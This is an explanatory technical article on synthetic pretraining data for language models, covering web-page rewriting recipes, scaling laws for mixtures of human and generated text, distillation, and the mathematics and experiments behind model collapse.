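The guided prompt, with its several stages of analysis and planning, seems to need a generator with more than a billion parameters, but there is no sign that it needs 27 billion or 70 billion. However, this comparison used good pages, and REWIRE was designed mainly for poor ones, where the generator has to supply whatever the page lacks. A large generator might still be worth using for those pages.

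The continuation prompt also requires the generator to write new material. With this prompt, on good pages, a generator with 12 billion parameters scored 14.79, compared with 13.73 for one with one billion. On poor pages, size made no real difference, and for summaries the larger generator did worse. Size may therefore matter when the generator has to add content, but the evidence is thin.

The recipes need very different amounts of compute. REWIRE takes about 88,000 hours on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, to generate 100 billion tokens. Niklaus's team used their findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens in the maths, FAQ, table and tutorial formats. They generated it with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, which took about 3,000 hours per 100 billion tokens. A student trained on the table portion and original web pages scored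 17.18, well above any result with Gemma in the format comparison.

### Original text and variety

Student models trained only on rewrites did worse than those also trained on original pages. The difference was small for maths problems (15.20 against 15.31) but large for tutorials (12.32 against 14.30). The exact share of rewrites mattered less, since mixtures with anywhere from 10% to 90% rewrites beat DCLM.

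The quality of the original pages in the mixture matters more than the quality of the pages being rewritten. Niklaus and colleagues turned FineWeb pages with low educational ratings into tutorials. Training on a mixture of the tutorials and those same pages gave a score of 9.63. The score rose to 12.99 when the tutorials were mixed with highly rated pages instead, which was better than using the highly rated pages alone. Maini and colleagues likewise found that rewrites of ordinary web pages were almost as useful as rewrites of good ones (48.6% against 49.2%), provided the other half of the training text was good. Using the ordinary pages without rewriting them gave 45.6%.

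SmolLM2's success as a generator is harder to explain. Models trained on its text averaged 16.55 across the four structured formats, while those trained on text from five other models of similar size averaged between 14.49 and 15.54. But its maths problems were poor by ordinary standards. Only 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen3, and 23% of its outputs contained no digits. Given the maths prompt and a page about the architect Paul R. Williams, it wrote a question about his career that involved no calculation.

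Niklaus's team thinks variety made up for the errors in SmolLM2's text. Of 10,000 maths problems that Qwen3 wrote, 7,619 began with the same ten characters. Qwen3 used only 40 different openings, while SmolLM2 used 1,897. The researchers call this sameness template collapse and suggest that a model trained on such text soon has nothing more to learn from it. But Gemma 3 used 1,857 openings, nearly as many as SmolLM2, and models trained on its text averaged only 14.72, while Falcon 3 used 476 and came second. SmolLM2's post-training included rewriting tasks, which may matter at least as much as variety.

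Better evidence that variety helps comes from longer training runs. Maini and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. Rewriting everything as questions and answers helped early on, but the advantage then levelled off. Their BeyondWeb recipe, which uses many formats and styles, kept increasing its lead over ordinary web text. It also beat Nemotron-CC's best synthetic data by 2.6 points in tests with eight-billion-parameter models. But BeyondWeb's rewrites started from a selected set of good pages, so the prompts may not account for all of the gain.

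DatologyAI has not released the dataset, so the result is hard to check. The two "BeyondWeb" prompts in the Hugging Face comparison, for summaries and continuations, are simple baselines from Maini's team, so the prompts' failure to beat DCLM shows little about BeyondWeb itself.

### Expanding a small specialist corpus

Variety is even more important when the source is small, because a generator that keeps paraphrasing the same few documents soon runs out of new ways to put them. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, worked with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. That is about a third of the size of the tax developer's collection of expert answers. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

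1. GPT-4 reads a document and lists its entities, meaning the people, places, concepts and other things that matter in it.
2. For each pair and each group of three entities, GPT-4 reads the document again and writes about how those entities are related in it.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of entities. An expert's answer that mentions ten tax concepts contains 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so it could produce 165 new documents. The researchers turned their 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, 350 times as many.

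They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the synthetic text and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the source documents, without giving it access to them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Continued pretraining on the original documents slightly lowered accuracy. Training on paraphrases helped, but adding more of them raised accuracy so slowly that the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

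GPT-4 got only 51.3% of the questions right without the texts. The smaller model ended up scoring higher, which suggests that much of what it learned came from the documents and not from GPT-4's memory.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which a document states some relations and implies others. If one sentence links a home office to a daily allowance, and another links that allowance to a yearly limit, a model may learn both links without learning that the limit applies to home offices. EntiGraph writes the missing link down. After *t* synthetic documents, the share of relations that the model knows is roughly

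$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1 - a_k)^t\right)$$

Here *p* is the share that the source states outright, and *C* is the further share that can be inferred by following chains of stated relations. Some missing relations are easier to fill in than others, so *a*_k is the chance that one more document will supply a particular relation, and μ(*k*) is the proportion of relations with that chance. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly as the harder relations remain, and levels off at *p* + *C*. This process cannot supply a fact that the source neither states nor implies, however much text the generator writes.

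A developer who can keep the documents available has the simpler option of letting the model search them while answering. The original Llama model scored 60.4% this way, higher than EntiGraph training achieved without the documents. Combining EntiGraph training with search gave 62.6%.

### Use in large models

Synthetic text now makes up a large part of some pretraining corpora. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) discloses one of the largest amounts. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the open 400-billion-parameter model, including about 6.5 trillion of web rewrites, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. The full training mixture had 20 trillion tokens, and the developers trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. If all the generated text went into the mixture, about two fifths of the pretraining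 data was synthetic.

NVIDIA produced 2.1 trillion new tokens for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) by applying the five Nemotron-CC prompts to web pages of medium-high quality. The generator was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. NVIDIA later trained the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered web pages and synthetic versions of them together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the rest. Other developers reuse these rewrites. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), for example, describes training on them for several epochs. Maini and colleagues list Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers report using rewrites or benefiting from them, but give no amounts.

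NVIDIA has also made synthetic data for law, including 5.4 million summaries of court cases and questions based on American federal regulations. In a test on a smaller Nemotron model, adding the new legal datasets to the last 100 billion tokens of training raised the average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. Several of the datasets contain the same kinds of task that LegalBench tests, such as identifying types of contract clause, so the tax developer should not expect an equal improvement on questions from real taxpayers.

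## How much human text can synthetic text replace?

A synthetic token can teach a model more or less than a human one, so making 40% of a training corpus synthetic does not necessarily reduce the human text needed by 40%. Estimates of the data efficiency of synthetic text range from about 1.5 times to more than ten times, depending mainly on the human text researchers start with and the text they test on.

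### A scaling law for rewrites

In October 2026, Roberts and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law to mixtures of human text and rewrites:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(R) + F(R, D, T)$$

*N* is still the number of parameters. *D* is now the total number of human and rewritten tokens, *R* is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and *T* is the number of distinct human tokens the developer has.

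In the original law, *E* was a constant. Here this floor on the loss varies with *R*, because it includes the KL divergence between the training mixture and the test text. The formula divides the test text into a part that human training text covers better and a part that rewrites cover better:

$$E(R) = E_0 - \lambda_n \ln\big(1 - (1-\rho_n)R\big) - \lambda_s \ln\big(\rho_s + (1-\rho_s)R\big)$$

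The two parts have sizes λ_n and λ_s. Rewrites are only ρ_n times as dense as human text in the first part, and human text is only ρ_s times as dense as rewrites in the second. The first logarithm is the harm from removing human text, and the second is the benefit of adding rewrites.

The researchers fitted these constants to models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the pages in FineWeb with high educational ratings, and on the FinePhrase rewrites of those pages. The resulting floor is 0.806 bits per byte with no rewrites, 0.730 with 10%, 0.723 with 33% and 0.790 with 100%. Using 10% rewrites therefore brings about 90% of the possible improvement. One constant, ρ_s, ended at the lowest value the fit allowed, so the curve's exact steepness near 0% is uncertain.

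The last term is a penalty for repeating human text, adapted from the additive law of Lovelace and colleagues:

$$F(R, D, T) = P\,(1-R)^s \left(\frac{(1-R)D}{T} - 1\right)_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero, so the penalty starts only after one full pass over the human text. Rewrites reduce the penalty by replacing some repeated tokens, and the factor (1 − *R*)^*s* shrinks what remains.

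### What generation adds to the bill

Most earlier studies treated generated text as free. Roberts and colleagues charge for it, with *N*_r standing for the number of parameters in the rewriter:

$$C_{\text{total}} = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

The paper's largest model has 21.9 billion parameters and was trained on 76 billion tokens. In the main run, 32% of those tokens were rewrites by SmolLM2, which has 1.71 billion parameters. Training takes about 131 billion operations per token (6 × 21.9 billion). Generating each rewritten token takes about 6.8 billion operations (4 × 1.71 billion), or 2.2 billion per token averaged over the whole mixture. Generation therefore adds 1.7% to the training compute. If the rewriter were as large as the model, the same share of rewrites would add 21% (4 × 0.32 / 6).

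For small models, generating text takes more compute than training on it, even when SmolLM2 is the generator. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best model size is about 0.55 billion parameters. Training a model of that size takes 3.3 billion operations per token, and generating a token with SmolLM2 takes twice as many.

The formula leaves out the computation used to train the rewriter. Training SmolLM2 took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, eleven times as many as the 22-billion-parameter run. Anyone can download SmolLM2, so most developers don't need to count this computation. A company building the most capable model in the world has no better model to download, so the researchers studied two settings.

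### When human text is plentiful

In the first setting, human text never runs out and the rewriter is an external model. The researchers fitted the law to small runs and used it to forecast the results at 10²² operations, 33 times the largest budget in that fit. They then trained four models at that budget, and the loss of the main run was within 1.1% of the forecast.

The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at a budget of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². According to the law, the whole increase in this setting occurs because a rewriter of fixed size takes a smaller part of the compute as the trained model grows. If rewriting took no compute, the best share would be about 33% at every budget.

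All four large models are the same size and trained on the same number of tokens. The losses below are in bits per byte. The first column is the average loss over Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of text from Wikipedia to 4chan. The last column is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, academic subjects and everyday situations.

| Training text | Paloma loss | Maths loss | Code loss | Question accuracy |
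|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| Rewrites only | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| SmolLM2, the rewriter | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |

The model with 32% rewrites had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 Paloma sources, after about a tenth of the training compute. So a student can surpass its generator, though this case is less surprising because the student has 13 times as many parameters and people wrote two thirds of its training text. The model trained on human text alone also had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on six sources. The student was compared with the instruction-tuned SmolLM2, the version that wrote the rewrites. Instruction tuning had raised SmolLM2's average loss from 0.943 to 0.972, and the student beats the untuned version on only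 three sources.

The benefit of the rewrites varied widely by type of text. The largest gains came on code and social media, and FineWeb-Edu contains almost no code and presumably little social media. Code alone accounts for a third of the improvement on Paloma. On the seven sources made up of ordinary web pages, encyclopedia articles and newspaper text, the rewrites lowered the loss by at most 0.016, and on two of them they raised it slightly. Accuracy on the questions hardly changed.

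The benefit of adding rewrites therefore depends heavily on the human corpus. Roberts and colleagues estimate that at 10²² operations, a developer using only FineWeb-Edu would need 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture. A second fit, to more of their runs, gives 12 times, with a 95% interval from 6 to 45. Both figures are extrapolations. When the team switched to DCLM, on which models already reach lower losses, the best share of rewrites fell to between 8% and 10%, even without counting the compute used to generate them. Rewrites lowered the loss floor by only 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.083 for FineWeb-Edu.

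### When human text runs out

The second setting is closer to the shortage that synthetic data is meant to relieve. The researchers fixed the human text at 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they also trained a rewriter of the same size with a single pass over the same tokens.

A model fresh from pretraining can't follow a request to rewrite a page, so each rewriter was first fine-tuned on 4,000 examples written by GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The examples covered 1,000 documents and totaled 7 million tokens. Two judge models preferred SmolLM2's version of the same page most of the time, and even the largest rewriter had an expected win rate of only 39%. Sample rewrites contain wrong arithmetic and invented details, and one contradicts a biology text.

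Mixtures containing these rewrites still beat the best run on human text alone at every size, and the advantage grew with compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites tested rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the human text to 71% with enough for 24.

At that share, the compute needed for 24 passes over the human text is enough for only about 81 billion training tokens, because some of it goes to generating the rewrites. About 58 billion of those tokens are rewrites, enough for 11 or 12 versions of each page, and the model trains on the human originals fewer than five times. Its Paloma loss was about 1.165, compared with 1.512 when the same compute was used for 24 passes over the human text. The best checkpoint saved during that human-text run had a loss of 1.241, so most of the apparent gap comes from training for too long on the same pages.

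The 71% figure is rough. The team tested six shares, with none between 47% and 71% or between 71% and 100%, and the fitted law predicts an optimum between 41% and 59%, depending on the model. For the largest model, the predicted optimum was 47%, which gave a loss about 1% higher than 71% did.

The students also outperformed their rewriters, but each student had more compute than its rewriter and was also trained on the human text. According to the paper, all its best shares apply to FineWeb-Edu, four rewriting styles and a single source of rewrites in each setting. Its compute formula assumes that each rewrite is as long as its source and that generating a token takes as much compute as processing an input token. The paper does not measure how faithful the rewrites are.

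### Many versions of the same page

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) reused the setting of their 2025 experiments, with 200 million human tokens, unlimited compute and a model with 300 million parameters. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Each training run mixed a stream of human documents with a second stream containing both the rewrites and the originals.

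The test text came from the same web corpus as the human training text, so the rewrites could not gain by resembling the test. Without rewrites, the best loss was 3.55, after careful tuning of weight decay and the number of epochs. With 32 rewrites per document it was 3.41. To turn this into data efficiency, the researchers used a curve for ordinary training with unlimited compute, where *D* is in billions of tokens:

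$$L = \frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}} + 1.89$$

On this curve, reaching a loss of 3.55 takes about 345 million tokens, and reaching 3.41 takes about 507 million. The ratio, calculated from unrounded losses, is 1.48, so rewriting lowered the tuned model's loss as much as 48% more human text would have.

The saving is modest for the amount of synthetic text required. The average rewrite has 708 tokens, so the generator wrote about 3.7 billion tokens to give the same benefit as 96 million human tokens, or nearly 40 synthetic tokens for each human one. The gain was also levelling off by the 32nd rewrite.

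The team did better by joining text about the same document into one long document, which they call a megadoc. The simpler version places all the rewrites of a page end to end, followed by the original. This required no extra generation and raised data efficiency to 1.64 times. In the other version, they cut the original into 33 pieces. At each of the 32 cuts, the generator saw the text before and after and wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that lead from one to the other. Inserting these passages raised data efficiency to 1.80 times. Because the passages are shorter than full rewrites, this version also needed fewer synthetic tokens for each human token saved, about 14.

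Megadocs helped even on short test documents. A megadoc quickly becomes longer than the 4,096 tokens the model can read at once, so the benefit doesn't depend on the model seeing all the versions together. Megadocs help partly because they delay overfitting. With 32 generations per document, the best megadoc runs could take five times as many training steps as with shuffled rewrites. With the settings that were best for shuffled rewrites, megadocs still gave a gain, but it no longer grew with the number of generations.

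### Why the estimates disagree

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) report a much larger benefit in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of synthetic text was usually about 30%, close to the figure that Roberts and colleagues later found. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web text alone, and training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse.

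The web text in that experiment was unfiltered, so some of the acceleration may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter could also do. The researchers had plenty of human text and tested their models on other collections, including Wikipedia, so their result is about the speed of training. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring how much human text synthetic text can replace, because they limited the human text and tested on more text of the same kind. They found that synthetic text reduced the amount of human text needed by a factor of less than two.

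*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger number. The team had a model pick out concepts from mathematical web pages, combined them into new questions, and fine-tuned existing Llama models on the questions and answers. *SynthLLM*, Microsoft Research Asia's summary for general readers, lists among the key findings that performance levels off at 300 billion synthetic tokens. That figure is an extrapolation to about 67 times the largest training set, which had 4.5 billion tokens. The extrapolation also puts the 3-billion-parameter model ahead of the 8-billion one at a trillion tokens, with 83.1% against 82.6% on the MATH benchmark, which is a reason to distrust it at that distance. The measured results are still impressive. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3% on MATH, compared with 48.9% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

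A different team, Qin and colleagues, is much more pessimistic in the 2026 paper that also revised the four-epoch rule. They forecast that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters and above. In their law, a paraphrased token is worth a fraction η of a human one, between 0 and 1, and the total value of all paraphrases has a ceiling. As a multiple of the human text, the ceiling is

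$$R^{*} = K \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho} N^{\sigma}$$

where *D* counts only the human tokens. For paraphrases, the fitted values are ln *K* = 30.50, ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30. With 20 human tokens per parameter, unlimited paraphrasing would be worth about eight times the human text for a model with 94 million parameters, but only 3% of it for one with 7 billion. The second figure extrapolates from models of at most 600 million parameters.

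Roberts and colleagues offer their 22-billion-parameter run as a counterexample to the pessimistic law. Under that law, a paraphrase is never worth more than a human token, so replacing 32% of the human text with rewrites could not have lowered the loss, yet the loss fell from 1.061 to 0.983. This refutes the forecast as a general rule about large models, but the two teams tested on different kinds of text. Qin and colleagues used documents held out from their own training corpus, while the gain in the larger run came mostly from text unlike FineWeb-Edu. For held-out text from the same corpus, the formula for *E*(*R*) implies that the best share of rewrites is zero as long as fresh human text is available.

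The amount of text per parameter differs too. The fuller version of the forecast is for a model with 7 billion parameters and at least 80 training tokens per parameter, whereas the 22-billion-parameter run had 3.5. No one has yet tested paraphrases on a model that is both that large and trained on that much text per parameter.

Kim and colleagues found that rewrites helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model more than a 300-million-parameter one when the human text was kept at 200 million tokens. This fits the formula above, whose exponents imply that if *D* is fixed, the ceiling rises by about 40% for a fivefold increase in model size. Under that formula, paraphrases lose value when the human text grows along with the model.

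### Where the gain comes from

Rewriting a page cannot reveal anything about the world that neither the page nor the generator contains. Information theory makes this precise with the data-processing inequality. Let *W* be the facts about the world, *H* the human text and *S* the synthetic text. If the generator has learned only from *H*, then

$$I(W; S) \leq I(W; H)$$

Here *I* is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality still holds when the generator's word choice is partly random, because randomness carries no information about tax rates or chemistry.

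Synthetic text can help when its generator has learned from more than *H*. SmolLM2 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, including collections of code and mathematics, and its rewrites can pass on some of what it learned from them, which is distillation. The inequality then limits *S* to the information in *H* and the generator's other training data combined, which may be far more than *H* alone contains.

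This is also why distillation is commercially attractive. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

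The other way to gain is to use compute to make existing information easier to learn. The inequality limits what a reader with unlimited time could work out from the text, but a model in training does only a fixed amount of computation on each token. The product of two large primes determines both primes, yet a document that also lists them is far more useful to anyone who can't factor the product. Similarly, the maths problem about Ana's working days contains no tax rules beyond those on the page it came from, but it gives the model a worked example.

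Kang and colleagues found that Llama models with 8 billion parameters wrote better rewrites than those with 3 billion, but that 70 billion brought no further gain and made the Wikipedia-style rewrites worse. Other teams that compared generators also found plateaus. If distillation explained most of the benefit, stronger generators should produce better training text, so these results are good evidence against that explanation when prompts tell the generator to restate a page. They are much weaker evidence about textbooks or maths problems, where the generator has to supply most of the content.

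A more direct test uses the same model as generator and student, so the generator has no extra knowledge to pass on. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind by some of the same researchers, using the 1.3 million tokens of articles and short books from the EntiGraph study. Repeated training on the originals improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of the model's own rewrites improved it by 16.6%. The generator still had to be competent, because rewrites from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model helped little and sometimes did harm.

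Roberts and colleagues extend this to rewriters they trained almost from scratch. The only outside help was 7 million tokens from GLM-5.2, equal to about 0.14% of the human corpus. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter student on rewrites from a 3-billion-parameter model. At the best mixtures of human text and rewrites, this closed at most 22% of the gap between students of the two sizes, and in one case it made the student slightly worse. With rewrites alone, it closed 52%. A better generator therefore matters most when the student has no human text to learn from directly.

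Some of the benefit in these experiments comes from less repetition. For three of the four model sizes, the fitted law gives mixtures with rewrites a lower floor than human text alone. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the two floors are equal, and under the law the increasing value of rewrites comes entirely from avoiding the repetition penalty.

Distillation is most visible in code and mathematics. With SmolLM2 as the rewriter, training only on rewrites worked best for both subjects, and the paper concludes that a model learns them more easily from SmolLM2's rewrites than from FineWeb-Edu. Outside data also helped the team's own rewriters in this way. When the team applied the full SmolLM2 post-training procedure to one of them, its rewrites lowered the students' Paloma loss by 0.046 on average. Programming code and one general collection, RedPajama, accounted for 80% of the reduction,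 and the loss rose on half of the 16 sources.

The difference is clearest on questions that test knowledge. With SmolLM2's rewrites, the estimated best share for those questions was about 75% at 10²² operations. With home-grown rewrites, the 3-billion-parameter model did best on human text alone until there was enough compute for more than six passes, and the 550-million-parameter model did best on human text alone at seven of the eight budgets. The settings differ in other ways, but the results fit the idea that rewriting can make facts easier to learn, while only outside text can supply missing ones.

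## When does training on generated data make models worse?

Generated data does the most harm when it repeatedly replaces human data. Each model then learns only from a sample of its predecessor's output, and anything the sample misses is lost to every later model. If developers keep the human data and add generated data to it, average quality usually holds up, though rare material can still fade. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for at least eight different outcomes, which explains much of their disagreement about how serious model collapse is.

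### How a rare case disappears

Suppose one in every 1,000 answers from the tax experts is about beekeepers, who can claim a special allowance for their hives. The developer trains a model on the experts' answers, has it write 1,000 answers, and trains the next model only on those. Assume each model learns the proportions in its training data perfectly, so the only errors come from chance.

Any one generated answer has a 0.999 chance of being about something else. The chance that this is true of all 1,000 is

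$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$$

About 37% of the time, then, the next model's training data contains no examples of the hive allowance. That model can't write about it, so the allowance can't come back. When the allowance survives, it usually appears in only one or two examples and faces the same risk in the next round. It has disappeared by the second round 53% of the time and by the tenth 84% of the time. A topic that makes up a tenth of the answers has almost no chance of disappearing in a single round.

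A real language model gives some probability to sentences that aren't in its training data, rather than copying proportions exactly, so it would still produce an answer for a beekeeper. But with nothing about hives in that data, the rule it gave would be a guess.

### How variety shrinks

Chance also narrows the range of common material. Suppose a model describes the length of tax answers with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The model draws 100 lengths from its curve. The next model calculates the mean and variance of those 100, draws 100 lengths from the new curve, and so on. The typical variance shrinks over successive models, even though the usual formula for estimating variance is unbiased, meaning that its overestimates and underestimates balance on average.

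This happens because the errors multiply. Each generation's variance is the previous generation's variance times a random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of samples. With 100 samples, the factor's variance is 2/99 ≈ 0.0202, so the factor typically differs from 1 by about 14%. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% multiplies the original variance by 1.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.98, a net loss of 2%.

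Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. For a factor that stays close to 1, the average of its logarithm is about minus half its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{s_{t+1}^2}{s_t^2}\right] \approx -\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{99} = -0.0101$$

Here *s*²ₜ is the variance in generation *t*. The typical variance has halved once these steps add up to −ln 2, or −0.693:

$$\frac{0.693}{0.0101} \approx 69 \text{ generations}$$

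More than a quarter of runs still have a larger variance than the original at that point, and these runs keep the average constant.

The half-life is about 0.69*n* generations, so for a sample of a million answers it would be about 690,000 generations. Larger samples preserve a case that occurs once in 1,000 answers, but the rarest cases, those that occur once per sample, each have a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, whatever the sample size.

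### The experiment that raised the alarm

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought model collapse to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They prove that in the Gaussian case the variance eventually goes to zero with certainty. They also distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the distribution (the rare cases), from late collapse, in which the output hardly resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

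Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error, which can build up over the generations:

- Statistical approximation error comes from using a limited number of samples. It causes all the losses in the two examples above and would vanish with infinitely many samples.
- Functional expressivity error comes from a model that cannot represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks.
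- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which can miss the best solution even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning on the articles and 34 after. The fine-tuned model then generated a dataset of the same size, in blocks of 64 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process.

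In one version, the researchers trained each model for five epochs and kept none of the original data. The paper reports that performance got worse "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" but does not explain how the starting 20 relates to the earlier 34. In the other version, they trained for ten epochs and included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and performance degraded only slightly. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the ninth-generation model was given a passage about medieval church towers and wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

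The generation method probably made the results worse. The researchers used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so the generator left out unlikely text by design. They also tested whether repetitive phrasing was the cause by penalising repeats, which doubled the perplexity compared with the original.

In March 2025, *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed one symbol in the theory. The original paper describes each new dataset as a mixture with a share α from the newest model, β from the previous generation's data and γ from the original data. It said that α and γ were zero in the mathematical examples, but it should have said β and γ. The correction changed no results.

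### Keeping the old data

The more damaging version of the OPT experiment throws away all earlier data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the earlier data and adding each new dataset to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, Eldan and Li's 470 million tokens of model-written children's stories, and started each generation with a fresh model. Held-out loss rose with each generation when they replaced the data, and by the eighth a model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". The loss stayed the same or fell when they kept the earlier data.

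Accumulation also gives later models more text to train on, which could have explained the difference. So the team ran a third version, discarding the old data each time but generating enough new data to match the size of the accumulated dataset. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then proved the same pattern for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from *T* real examples. It then writes new answers for the same inputs, with random noise added, and the next model learns from those. Write *w*ᵢ for the weights of model *i*, and *e*ᵢ for the error that the noise in batch *i* would cause in a model trained on that batch alone. If each batch replaces the last, every model inherits its predecessor's weights plus a new error:

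$$w_i = w_{i-1} + e_i$$

If the batches accumulate, the weights of model *i* are the average of what the *i* batches would give separately. The first *i* − 1 batches together give *w*ᵢ₋₁, and the new one gives *w*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ, so

$$w_i = \frac{(i-1)\,w_{i-1} + (w_{i-1} + e_i)}{i} = w_{i-1} + \frac{e_i}{i}$$

The new batch is only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise has only 1/*i* of the effect. The errors are independent, which means that their expected squares add up. After *n* generations the expected squared error is

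$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n \qquad\quad \text{accumulating: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and *d* is the number of inputs. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that the sum in brackets approaches π²/6, about 1.645, if it continues for ever. Accumulation therefore makes the error at most 65% larger than that of the first model, which learned only from real data. In multiples of that first model's error, the three ways of handling data compare as follows:

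| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The middle column grows slowly, as the logarithm of the number of generations, but it has no upper limit, so a large amount of generated data doesn't fully make up for discarding the real data.

A model that generates shapes of molecules behaved like the language models. However, the error of a model that generates faces kept rising under accumulation, although much more slowly than under replacement. Its faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to have disappeared.

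### Why a small synthetic share can still do harm

Six months later, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, larger datasets can stop improving a model. They also studied linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

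$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how far the synthetic answers are, on average, from what the true rule would give. As the dataset grows, the first term shrinks but the second stays the same, so the error levels off unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

The two results differ because the synthetic data has different faults. In the experiment with accumulating batches, the generated answers come from a model fitted to the real data, so the model's mistakes are random and get smaller if every batch is larger. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a generator that is wrong by a fixed amount, however much real data there is, so adding more of its output reinforces the same mistake. Web text written by an outdated model is closer to the second case, since nobody will go back and correct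 it.

A small share of synthetic data, though, does much less harm than the phrase "strong model collapse" might suggest, because the second term depends on the square of *p*. With 100 inputs and both σ² and *c*² equal to 1, a 1% synthetic share makes the second term 0.0001, and the first term falls to that level only when the dataset reaches a million examples. A 10% share makes the second term 0.01, which the first term reaches at 10,000 examples.

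The researchers also trained image models on handwritten digits, where the improvement from extra data leveled off. In their language experiment, they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on stories and another model's imitations of them. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement, and they expect it to level off eventually. Language models wrote both the "real" stories in this experiment and the stories in TinyStories, so neither study shows what happens with the full variety of human writing.

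The formula also leaves out any benefit from a generator that supplies information missing from the real data. Rewrites lowered the loss in this way in the experiments by Roberts and colleagues.

### What accumulation needs in order to work

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) asked when accumulating data protects models in general, not just very simple ones like linear regression. They studied maximum likelihood, the principle behind pretraining, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. In each generation, the latest model adds *n* samples to the existing data, and the next model trains on all of it.

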